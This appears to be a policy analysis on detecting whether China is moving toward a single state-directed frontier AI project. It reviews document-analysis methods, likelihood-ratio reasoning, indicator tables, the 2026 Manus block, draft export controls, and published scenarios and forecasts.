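An effort on the American scale would be harder to fit into the central science budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, or about 670 billion yuan. Spending that amount over five years would take nearly a third of the science budget each year, but it would equal only about 7 percent of the official defence budget. The effort would therefore probably show up in purchases of chips and electricity before it showed up in the accounts.

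State companies may be the most likely route for the money, because the state has already used them this way. If the press figures are right, state investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek in a single round, about four-fifths of what the imagined project would need in a year, and China Mobile alone supplied about 8 billion. None of it had to come from the science budget. Outsiders learned who had invested because a Chinese company's registry entry changes when someone buys shares in it. If China Mobile had instead spent the 8 billion on a data centre and let one laboratory use it, the registry would have had no new shareholder to record.

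## Systematic methods for detecting policy change in Chinese documents

Analysts can disagree about what the same verb, missing ministry or budget line means. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to replace such impressions with repeatable methods. Some methods search for keywords, one tracks what the *People's Daily* puts on its front page, and the newest compares earlier and later policy paragraphs. None looks specifically for a single frontier AI project.

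### Watching names and keywords

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang et al., July 2022), published four months before ChatGPT came out, proposed a "watchboard" for CSET, a system that alerts analysts to signs of a defined development. The watchboard would show who in China was taking what steps toward general AI.

The database contains organizations, people and the connections between them, such as shared papers and locations. The team started with about 30 organizations it already knew. It then added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors from Chinese academic journals.

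Three lists define what the system looks for. The first contains general indicators, including bigger budgets, concentrations of computing power, movements of known researchers, and the "disappearance" of important scientists or lines of research. The second contains research topics, such as AI control and whole-brain emulation. The third contains English and Chinese search terms. Software periodically runs these terms against the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and news and web pages. The tool also plots how often each topic appears in the news.

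Several of the general indicators would matter for a single frontier project, but the lists include no weights or thresholds for them. One entry, "'black' AI programs" (secret ones), is what an analyst would be trying to infer from the other entries. Many of the search terms come from cognitive science and philosophy ("brain in a vat", "cyborg"), so they are better for finding research papers than orders to pool chips.

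A 2017 survey dropped Xiamen University from its list of AGI programmes after a project there ended. In 2021, the team's searches found a new AI institute at the university, professors who spoke of AGI as a goal, and 93 papers written jointly with people at Tencent. The team found no active AGI programme but concluded that the university was moving back toward one. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since joint papers show only that people work together.

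The team failed to notice a large AI complex growing in Wuhan, although the signs were public. A Wuhan University school ranked second in the country for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, and a scientist in the city had won a brain-mapping grant of about $10 million, which the team had set aside as an outlier. The team also missed the opening of the city's AI computing centre in May 2021. It had searched Xiamen because it already suspected that city, but it had no such suspicion about Wuhan.

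Hannas and colleagues wanted a staff of about eleven, more than half of them Chinese linguists, and offered to give the methods to any suitable non-commercial organization. It is unclear whether anyone accepted. Three of the four researchers later published the 2025 study of Wuhan's AI institutes, so the research continued, though the alert system may not have.

### Surprises on the front page of the *People's Daily*

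The Policy Change Index does not need a preset list of terms or topics to track. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong 2018) assumes that the Party uses its newspaper to prepare people for new policies, so a change in what the newspaper treats as important should come before a change in policy. The dataset in the April 2019 version contains 1.9 million articles published since 1946, about 12 percent of them from the front page.

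For each quarter, they trained a model on the previous five years of articles to guess from the text, and from details such as its length, whether an article had been on the front page. They held back a fifth of those articles and scored the model on them. Then they scored the same model on the new quarter. The score, called F1, combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

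Precision is the share of the model's front-page guesses that were right, and recall is the share of real front-page articles that it found. The index is the absolute difference between the two F1 scores. If the model scores 0.70 on the held-back articles and 0.55 on the new quarter, the index is 0.15, and the paper's editors have probably changed their priorities.

The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown in reform of 2004–05. It gave no warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert move against his opponents, or of the 2008 stimulus, a response to a sudden crisis. It also missed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the pause in reform that followed. The newspaper ran only one article on the crackdown, which was barely a hundred characters long.

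These results are retrospective. Chan and Zhong chose the list of major events from histories written afterwards, and their model learned word meanings from *People's Daily* text up to 2017, so even its "forecast" for 1958 used some later information. The Mercatus Center claims on its *International Freedom and Trade* page that the index gives a better understanding of the leadership's plans than many China experts' predictions do, but the paper tests the index against historical events, not experts' forecasts.

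A secret AI project would resemble the cases the index missed. Even a public project might not move the index, because it is a single number covering all policy and AI is a small part of the front page. Someone has to read samples of the misclassified articles to find out what a rise is about. The Policy Change Index code page describes an index that can be updated every quarter, but the code last changed in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Policy Simulation Library* listing.

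### Signs that officials write with AI

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) instead examines whether officials are using AI to write their documents. Its pilot study therefore provides evidence about the diffusion of AI inside the government but does not measure whether AI policy has changed.

The dataset contains 3,068 documents from ten Chinese and American sources, with up to 100 per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 (before 25 April). The Chinese sources are the cyberspace regulator, the science ministry's work briefings, commentary in the army's newspaper, and the central government website's sections for State Council documents, ministry documents and official policy commentary.

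For the three website sections, the researchers kept only documents that contained at least one of the Chinese terms for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "large language model", "large model", "generative AI" and "AI". Because the Chinese terms for AGI and generative AI contain the word for AI, the filter mostly finds documents that mention AI at all, even as one item in a long list. To avoid counting texts twice, the researchers removed documents that the cyberspace regulator or the science ministry had issued alone.

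A commercial detector, Pangram, then estimated how much of each document a language model had written. The estimates for all ten sources were close to zero in 2021. By 2026 they averaged 7 percent for the Chinese sources (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 12 percent) and 5 percent for the American ones. The cyberspace regulator reached 13 percent and the science ministry 11 percent, although the ministry's figure comes from only 42 documents and could plausibly range from 2 to 21 percent.

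The rise from almost nothing is probably real, but the exact levels are less certain, because few independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text exist and the company helped fund the study. If the results hold up, they create a small problem for close readers of Chinese documents. One commentary on the regulator's site, about digital services for foreign visitors, scored 100 percent on Pangram. If a language model drafts such texts, a new adjective may reflect the model's usual wording more than an official's decision.

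### Comparing an earlier paragraph with a later one

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) presents the method closest to what a human analyst does. It compares pairs of policy paragraphs, one issued after the other. A coder first decides whether both govern the same policy and, if they do, what the later one does to the earlier one. Chang, Ang and Sun trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs that experts had labelled this way, then applied it to AI policy up to 2024. The last column of the table covers 3,477 pairs of central government AI texts from the Xi era.

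| Category | What the later text does | Example from the 1,000 pairs | Share of AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Governs a different policy | Two cities each regulate their own gas supply | 85.3% |
| Consistency | Continues the policy without material change | Xuzhou reissues a yearly notice on work-injury benefits | 6.9% |
| Expansion | Adds coverage, resources or obligations, or makes rules stricter | The water ministry adds staffing standards to its policy on village water supply | 7.6% |
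| Restriction | Removes coverage or relaxes obligations | Guangdong exempts named steel mills from a special electricity price | 0.1% |
| Reversal | Repeals the policy or a material part of it | Lüliang repeals its 2020 opinions on stock-market listings | 0.1% |

The 85.3 percent mostly reflects how the researchers chose pairs. They matched texts from the same agency, reissued documents, and paragraphs with similar wording, and most of these pairs concerned different policies. About 510 pairs were related. Slightly more than half of those were expansions, and fewer than a dozen were restrictions or reversals. Central AI policy therefore seems to have grown mainly by addition. Chang and colleagues use the many expansions to argue that Beijing has not been steadily tightening control over AI, but "expansion" covers both more support for AI and stricter rules for AI companies, so the expansions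 do not settle whether control has tightened.

An invented pair of sentences shows how the labels work. The earlier text reads, "Encourage companies to share spare computing power," and the later one reads, "Companies shall reserve a fifth of their computing power for the designated national model." The pair is related because both sentences govern the sharing of companies' computing power, and the label is expansion because the later sentence replaces encouragement with an obligation. The label would also be expansion if the later text had read, "Encourage companies and universities to share spare computing power." The five categories therefore do not distinguish a change that would transform Chinese AI policy from one that would hardly matter.

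The classifier gave the same label as the experts for 62.6 percent of the 1,000 pairs. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.524. Two human experts who independently labelled the same 119 pairs reached 0.527, so the classifier agrees with the experts about as well as a second expert would. General-purpose models without this training did much worse; GPT-5, for example, matched the experts on 42 percent of pairs.

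The two experts did not agree very often on how a policy had changed. In the 20 cases where both thought it had continued, grown or shrunk, they chose the same one of the three only 7 times. One expert later relabelled 117 difficult pairs under a stricter rule for what counts as the same policy, and the classifier's kappa against those labels was 0.11.

The shares for AI policy are also the classifier's predictions, which people have checked only in a small sample. When it called one of the 1,000 pairs an expansion, it was right about 54 percent of the time. At that rate, only about 140 of the roughly 264 central AI expansions would be real. The true number could be higher or lower, because the 1,000 pairs were chosen to contain many more changes than ordinary documents do. The data also stop before the AI Plus opinions of 2025 and the current five-year plan.

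### What automated reading gets wrong

Provinces repeat central slogans, so a single decision in Beijing can look like widespread activity. In the same study, provincial AI texts supplied 61,834 of the Xi-era pairs, almost 18 times as many as the central texts. Only 1.6 percent of provincial pairs showed any policy change, compared with 9.7 percent of those from the highest national bodies. More than a quarter of the provincial pairs came from Jilin, where 0.5 percent showed a change.

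Similar wording also misleads people. Chang and colleagues reviewed 158 of their expert-labelled pairs whose two texts came, or might have come, from different jurisdictions. They changed 60 to "unrelated", since one city cannot revise another city's policy. An analyst can avoid much of this error by counting a central directive and its local copies as one event, then reading the local documents that add something. Anhui, where 15.5 percent of pairs showed a change, would be a better place to start than Jilin.

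Mention counts can rise even when a document assigns no new task, which makes the jump in the current five-year plan hard to interpret. They can also fall while a policy gains importance. Atkinson and O'Bryan's filter yielded 68 State Council documents for 2021 and 48 for 2025, the year of the AI Plus opinions. Counting commands seems better than counting mentions, and Chang and colleagues tried a version of this using an existing coding of how strongly each paragraph binds officials. They predicted that a policy had expanded if the later document was more forceful. The predictions were barely better than chance, partly because fewer than a fifth of the document pairs had enough coded paragraphs. An analyst still has to check whether a text names a new task, someone to do it and a deadline.

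The classifier performs best on reversals, but the researchers found candidates for that category largely by searching for phrases such as "repeal" and "cease enforcement", so its score applies mainly to open repeals. It could more easily miss a reversal like China's 2022 retreat from Zero-COVID, which officials justified in terms of growth and social stability. Incorrect dates can also cause errors. In a check of ten changes that the classifier had found in newer documents, one was an old, repealed text that a government website had reposted with a later date.

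Some documents disappear from government websites. The science ministry removed a 2025 announcement of ethics guidelines and both attached files after Atkinson and O'Bryan first collected it, and they could not recover it. The ministry's site keeps its work briefings only from late 2023, so they took all the briefings from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. Researchers who want to compare texts over several years have to save them on the day they appear. Archives don't help with plans that the government never publishes, such as the science plan for 2021–2035.

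The hardest problem is the lack of training examples. Chang and colleagues noticeably improved their classifier with just 50 expert-labelled pairs, and improved it much more with about 800, but researchers have no confirmed case of a unified Chinese AI project to train a model on. The bomb programme is a poor substitute because it was secret.

The developers of the Policy Change Index faced a milder form of this problem in 2019, when they tried to predict whether Beijing would crack down on protests in Hong Kong. Their one earlier case was the Tiananmen protests, and they measured how closely the *People's Daily*'s coverage of Hong Kong resembled its coverage of Tiananmen. *The "Value" of Propaganda*, their article on predicting rare events, assumes that propaganda often changes before policy does. That is plausible for a crackdown that needs public support, but much less so for a laboratory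 that the state wants to hide.

Without a confirmed case, nobody can measure how often a detector would miss a real project. A program that always returned "no project" would have made no errors known outside the Chinese leadership. False alarms are easier to estimate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 3,477 central AI pairs, it would produce about 35 false alarms, and an analyst would have to read all of them to rule them out.

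## Which changes would mark a shift to a single state-directed project

Analysts have no confirmed Chinese AI project to test signs against, but they can rank the signs by comparing how often each would appear if Beijing had a single state-directed project with how often it would appear without one. Older programmes suggest that orders taking specialists from their employers are a stronger sign than announcements of large sums. Such orders are in the record of the bomb programme but not of the chip fund, while officials announced large sums for chips without putting anyone in command. These cases cannot yield percentages, so the percentages in the worked example below are invented.

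### How far a sign should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a sign if a project exists, divided by the chance of seeing it if no project exists. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it appears equally often either way. To use the ratio, an analyst starts with a prior, the probability they would give before seeing the sign, and converts it to odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

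Suppose the prior probability that China has a single frontier project is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 imaginary versions of China, 50 have the project and 950 do not. Suppose also that a leader's speech calling for a national effort on AI appears in 80 percent of the worlds with a project and 40 percent of those without, a likelihood ratio of 2. The speech then appears in 40 worlds with a project and 380 without, so an analyst who hears it should raise the estimate from 5 percent to 40 out of 420, or about 9.5 percent.

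An order to move companies' chips to one laboratory is a rarer sign. Suppose it becomes public in 50 percent of the worlds with a project and 2 percent of the others, a ratio of 25. The 2 percent is perhaps because an ordinary emergency exercise can look similar. The sign then appears in 25 worlds with a project and 19 without, so the estimated probability of a project rises to about 57 percent.

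If no such order appears, 25 project worlds and 931 others remain, and the estimate falls to about 2.6 percent. The absence of the speech would lower the estimate more, to about 1.7 percent, with 10 project worlds and 570 others remaining. Almost every project would produce such a speech, so its absence is fairly good evidence against a project, even though its presence is poor evidence for one. But Chinese leaders talk about AI so often that an analyst is unlikely to observe that absence.

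If the leadership kept most such orders secret, the absence of a published order would be weaker evidence against a project. The order might become public in only 5 percent of cases where a project exists and 0.2 percent of cases where none does. The ratio is still 25, so seeing the order would be just as convincing as before, but not seeing it would lower the estimated probability of a project only from 5 percent to 4.8. The weapons programme was closer to this case, since it published almost nothing about itself.

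The smaller of the two percentages is the hardest to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If officials would issue such an order 6 percent of the time without a project, rather than 2 percent, seeing one raises the estimated probability of a project to about 30 percent instead of 57. Most of the work in reading a Chinese directive is therefore finding out how often officials write similar ones for ordinary reasons.

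The prior matters just as much. Two analysts who agree about what the order means can still disagree about whether China has a project. With the original figures for the order, an analyst who starts at 1 percent ends at 20 percent, and one who starts at 20 percent ends at 86 percent.

### Why copied slogans count once

Provincial officials repeat central phrases whether or not there is a project behind them. If nine provinces copy the phrase from the leader's speech into their own plans, each copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1 once the analyst knows about the speech, and the estimate should stay at the 9.5 percent reached after the speech. An analyst who instead treats the speech and the nine plans as ten separate signs, each with a ratio of 2, multiplies the odds by 1,024 and concludes that a project is 98 percent likely.

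If one of the nine provincial plans added a requirement of its own, such as that a local company release its engineers to a laboratory in another province, that addition would have a separate cause and should get a separate likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratios of two signs can be multiplied if the signs are linked only through the project itself. If the speech and the order to move chips both appeared and met this condition, the combined ratio would be 50 and the estimate about 72 percent. News reports need the same check for independence. Ten outlets that relay one Reuters story add no evidence beyond that story, and when a proposal moves from private talks to a published draft, the draft clarifies the same policy and is not a separate sign.

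### What to look for

If the prior probability of a project is 5 percent, a sign must be 19 times as likely with a project as without one to raise that probability to 50 percent. In the table, "high" means roughly ten times as likely or more, "medium" means three to ten times, and "low" means less than three. These grades are judgements. "None found" means that the known documents, speeches and company records on these institutions contain no example, but officials could have made such a decision without publishing it.

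| Change | Wording or act to look for | Innocent explanation | Strength | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | | |
| Slogan | A leader ties the whole-nation system to AI | The phrase covers many fields | Low: common without a project | Present since April 2025 |
| One national model | A target for a single model, with a date and a required level of ability | A ministry wants one shared model for its offices | Medium: ordinary policy sets plural targets | None found; the manufacturing target is three to five models |
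| **Organization** | | | | |
| Named command body | A committee or headquarters for frontier AI, with a named head who can give ministries and companies tasks | A body for AI safety or adoption | High: promotion does not need the power to give orders | None found; the Central Science and Technology Commission covers all of science |
| Designated lead laboratory | One laboratory or company "shall" deliver the national model, and others "shall" send staff | A consortium on one research topic | Medium: rivals could carry on outside it | None found |
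| Rivals stop | Several leading developers end frontier training within months, or merge their teams | Losses, chip shortages, a move to closed models | High: competitors rarely stop together | None found; more companies are joining |
| **Budget** | | | | |
| Dedicated budget line | Several years' money for one recipient to build one model | A research programme that splits its money among many teams | High: a single recipient implies a single delivery | None found; published totals could hide it |
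| State shareholding | A state fund buys into a leading developer | Ordinary investment | Low: the state buys into rivals too | Present at DeepSeek and others |
| **Control** | | | | |
| Requisition of private compute | Owners "shall" hand over or reserve chips for one user | Disaster powers; paid, voluntary sharing | High: a utility has no reason to favour one user | None found |
| Mandatory state access to models | Developers "shall" give the state a model before release, or exclusive use of it | Safety tests and censorship | Medium: security agencies would want this without a project | Partial: public models need filing before launch; no exclusive access found |
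| Export limits | Developers need a licence to send a model abroad | Protection of trade secrets and security | Low: states restrict exports for many reasons | Draft list; registration in force |

Observers could easily mistake a new AI body for a sign of a single state-directed project. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for an AI security supervision platform, stronger security reviews, and specific laws on AI research and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen wants the platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, which it could do without telling laboratories what to build. If Beijing set it up, foreign headlines might well still call it a national AI command centre. Its membership and powers would show whether it could direct AI development. The special committee of 1962 included the people who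 controlled the engineers and factories it needed, so an AI body with only regulators on it would be weak evidence of a shift to a single project.

Analysts also have to distinguish requisition from the ordinary promotion of shared computing. RAND used the word "pool" to describe the national computing network, and a reader who saw that word in a new directive might mistake it for requisition. Whether the computing serves many users or one model is a better guide than the wording. The 2010 mobilization law already allows requisition once the state has ordered a mobilization, so officials using that power would be a stronger sign than a new clause that repeats it.

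Mandatory access is harder to grade as evidence because China already has a mild form of it. Since 2023, developers have had to file public-facing AI models with regulators before launch. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025. Most developers file a model family once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry, and the registry does not cover research that a company keeps to itself. Regulators therefore have an ordinary reason to demand filings on every update and on unreleased models, so a rule requiring them would be weak evidence. A rule that let the state keep a model for its own use and stopped the developer from selling it to anyone else would be much stronger evidence.

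### What continued competition is worth

The best evidence against a full merger is that the companies still compete with one another. Qian reads the registry as showing that private companies drive development and local governments compete to attract them. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, counts 5,100 AI firms and describes how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024 and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75 percent price cut for V4 Pro. Companies also poach each other's researchers, and provinces fund rival champions.

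Companies are also still entering the field. *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry starting to develop their own large language models, as if Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash had decided to compete with OpenAI. *China’s Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", a description that fits the record better than "free market" or "single plan".

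An open merger of China's leading developers would almost always end their price wars and their hiring of one another's staff. Continued competition, like the missing speech in the invented example, therefore makes a full merger much less likely. It is much weaker evidence against a small hidden project. Some of the competition may also concentrate the industry without state action. Lin writes that the 2024 price cuts reduced the number of mid-sized firms. If more of them fail in 2027, an analyst will have to check whether the state closed them or competition drove them out of business.

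### The Manus decision

In 2026 the state took several steps to keep AI companies and their technology in China. The most dramatic was blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta had agreed in December 2025 to buy it for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement that did not name Meta, and told the parties to withdraw. BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the decision came from the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment.

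The state also put pressure on Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao. Officials called them to Beijing for meetings in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore site without them.

The travel ban matters most for a frontier project, which would need some way to keep researchers from leaving. It shows that Beijing will restrict even the founders of a company that has moved abroad. But keeping two people in China is much weaker control than telling them which laboratory to work for. The NDRC's order stopped a sale but did not assign Manus to a state laboratory or give its engineers to anyone else.

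Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, describe the decision as an unexpected reversal that apparently reflected concern about the transfer of advanced technology. A government with that concern would probably have blocked the deal even without a single state-directed project. A government with such a project would have been somewhat more likely to block it, because it would mind losing the people more. The block is therefore weak evidence of a project, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. Analysts quoted by Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, thought the case could set a precedent, and six months later the commerce ministry proposed rules that would make it one.

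### From talks on foreign access to a draft export rule

In early July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month meeting AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad), about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* explains that the talks covered both closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the proposal also covered unreleased models. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the Reuters story, one option was to bar future powerful models from public release or restrict them to domestic use.

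If a model were restricted to domestic use, Chinese companies could still build and sell it, and their rivals could still learn from it. A ban on public release would come closer to the exclusive access in the table, but only if the state then used the model itself.

Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) summarizes a broader account that followed in the *Financial Times*. According to that account, officials were also asking how to stop Western buyers acquiring leading start-ups, and whether to stop foreign chipmakers producing chips that Chinese companies had designed. The companies told them that tighter rules would slow China down. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reports that Reuters could not verify the story, and that the ministry and the companies did not respond to its questions. The companies were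 arguing with their regulators about commercial costs, which is mild evidence that nobody had taken command of them.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft. Announcement 48 proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a licence to send abroad the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets them out:

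- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, by 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit. The ministries probably took the threshold from a 2023 American executive order that used the same figure, since the commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. The threshold is therefore weak evidence that anyone in China has secretly reached it. The other tests cover existing models from competing companies. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

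The exemptions make the draft look even less like preparation for a single project. A commerce ministry spokesperson says in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and that open-source work would get automatic licences. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and paid programming interfaces. A leadership that meant to keep the best model for itself would have little reason to offer these exemptions, unless it expected to keep that model entirely secret.

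One part of the announcement took effect immediately and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses its technology abroad, or comes under foreign ownership, as in a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. Exporters must state who will receive the technology and how it will be used. ChinaTalk sees no precedent for this interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license. Through registration, the state learns where models are going, but companies do not have to give it the models.

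The AI rules are part of a wider package of export controls, and such controls do not by themselves indicate a single national project. Twelve of the package's 40 technologies concern solar power and five concern biomedicine, and in the same week the commerce ministry tightened controls on drones, tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Beijing had also used the catalogue for software before. It added algorithms in 2020 after Washington threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

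Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. If the final version dropped the automatic licences for open-source models, it would tighten export controls but still be weak evidence of a single state-directed project. A version that also restricted release inside China would deserve much more attention, because protecting trade secrets from foreigners would not explain the domestic restriction.

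The July talks and the October draft are stages of one policy, and the rule on foreign ownership came partly from the Manus case. Counting the Manus decision, two news reports and the draft as four independent signs would repeat the mistake of counting provincial slogans. Together they show that the state increasingly treats its AI companies as assets it must not lose. This would make it easier for the state to start a single project later, because the companies, their founders and their models would still be within its jurisdiction.

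### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July 2026, while the ministry's talks were still private, ChinaTalk wrote three scenarios for what Beijing would do with a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, the American company Anthropic's model with very strong hacking abilities. In all three, Z.ai has built such a model, called GLM 6.

In the first scenario, Z.ai puts the model online for anyone to download. Security researchers find that it can discover unknown software flaws, and businesses around the world rush to use it because it is cheap. Beijing is torn between the risk of cyberattacks and the chance to overtake American companies. It lets the release stand but examines later models closely before they come out.

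The second version is a staged release, modelled on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which limited early access to Mythos. Z.ai, afraid of punishment, proposes the scheme to the cyberspace regulator. Ministries and large state companies such as State Grid get the model first and use it to find holes in their own systems, while the security ministry uses it to look for ways to attack others. The evaluation drags on because no official wants to be blamed for approving the release. Other companies get access months later, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.

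In the third, the regulator rewrites its registry rules so that developers must report every major update and give the state indefinite exclusive access. Z.ai supplies the full model to government bodies, including the military, and sells a weaker one to everyone else. The state helps "persuade" rival developers to sign over their chips in China and Southeast Asia. Researchers on the government side go through vetting and surrender their passports, and the regulator sometimes takes star researchers from other companies.

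| Writer | Open release | Staged release | National champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The 10 to 45 percent estimates for the national champion apply only once a Chinese model of this strength exists. The notes for an August episode of ChinaTalk's podcast gave two forecasts of when that will happen. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted the end of 2026, and the research group IAPS predicted February 2027. The episode, with guests Kevin Xu and Matt Sheehan, also predicted a staged release started by the state, with ministries and central state companies joining first.

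The national-champion scenario is also broader than a single frontier project. The other developers lose computing power and cannot publish their models, but they keep making slow progress on their own. The scenario therefore meets the test of authority over compute but not the test that rivals stop competing. If half of the cases in which Z.ai became the champion led to a full merger (the half is another invented figure), the writers' range would shrink to between 5 and about 23 percent.

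All four writers have seen the same evidence but started with different priors, so one ambiguous new document would probably leave them disagreeing about as much as before.

The scenarios are useful mainly because they contain acts that an outsider could check. In the third scenario, the turning point is a change to the registry rules in September 2026. The nearest known counterpart by December was the export draft, which governs what leaves the country and gives no ministry exclusive use of anything. A staged release would be harder to interpret, because giving ministries access first resembles mandatory state access in the table. The length of the privilege would help to tell them apart, since early access for a few months fits a safety test, while exclusive access with no end date fits a state that wants the model for itself.

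### AI 2027's forecast of nationalization

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known prediction of a single Chinese project. It is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, based on trends, war games and advice from specialists. In its chapter on mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one. Xi, who had preferred manufacturing to software, gives in to the hawks and starts nationalizing AI research.

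The companies immediately begin sharing information, and over the following year the best researchers form a collective led by DeepCent. The state builds a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and housing for the researchers. The collective uses almost 50 percent of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. This would meet at least three of the four tests of a single project, and probably the fourth, since a state that sends most of its new chips to one site must be paying for it in some way.

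No report of such a nationalization has surfaced, and much of what happened in 2026 suggests China was not moving toward one. DeepSeek sold shares to dozens of outside investors. The Straits Times reports that in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A company about to lose its researchers and most of the chips it might buy would be unlikely to make such plans. The manufacturing target was still for several models, and rival companies were still building side by side in Ulanqab.

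Parts of the forecast look more accurate. Chinese developers were short of chips, and the leadership paid more attention to frontier AI in 2026 than before, enough to restrict founders' travel and take a stake in a leading company. The scenario was wrong, at least so far, to expect a worried leadership to merge the companies. Beijing mostly restricted their ability to leave and helped fund several of them at once.

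The lack of a merger is weaker evidence against the scenario than it first seems, because the scenario has the merger taking a year and finishing in mid-2027. A private instruction to share research could also have gone out in the summer of 2026 without outsiders knowing. The chip figures are easier to use as evidence against the forecast. If four-fifths of new chips had gone to one site for several months, the other developers and their customers would have run short. The scenario was also presented as one of many possible futures. According to a later clarification, 2027 had been the forecasters' most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so the Chinese part could turn out to be late instead of wrong.

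In February 2026, a small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, put the chance that the Party would nationalize AI research by late 2026 at 9 percent. If a nationalization on this scale had a 90 percent chance of visibly disrupting rival companies by December, and such disruption had a 5 percent chance of happening without one, then the lack of any visible disruption lowers the market's 9 percent to about 1 percent. The 90 and 5 percent figures are also invented.
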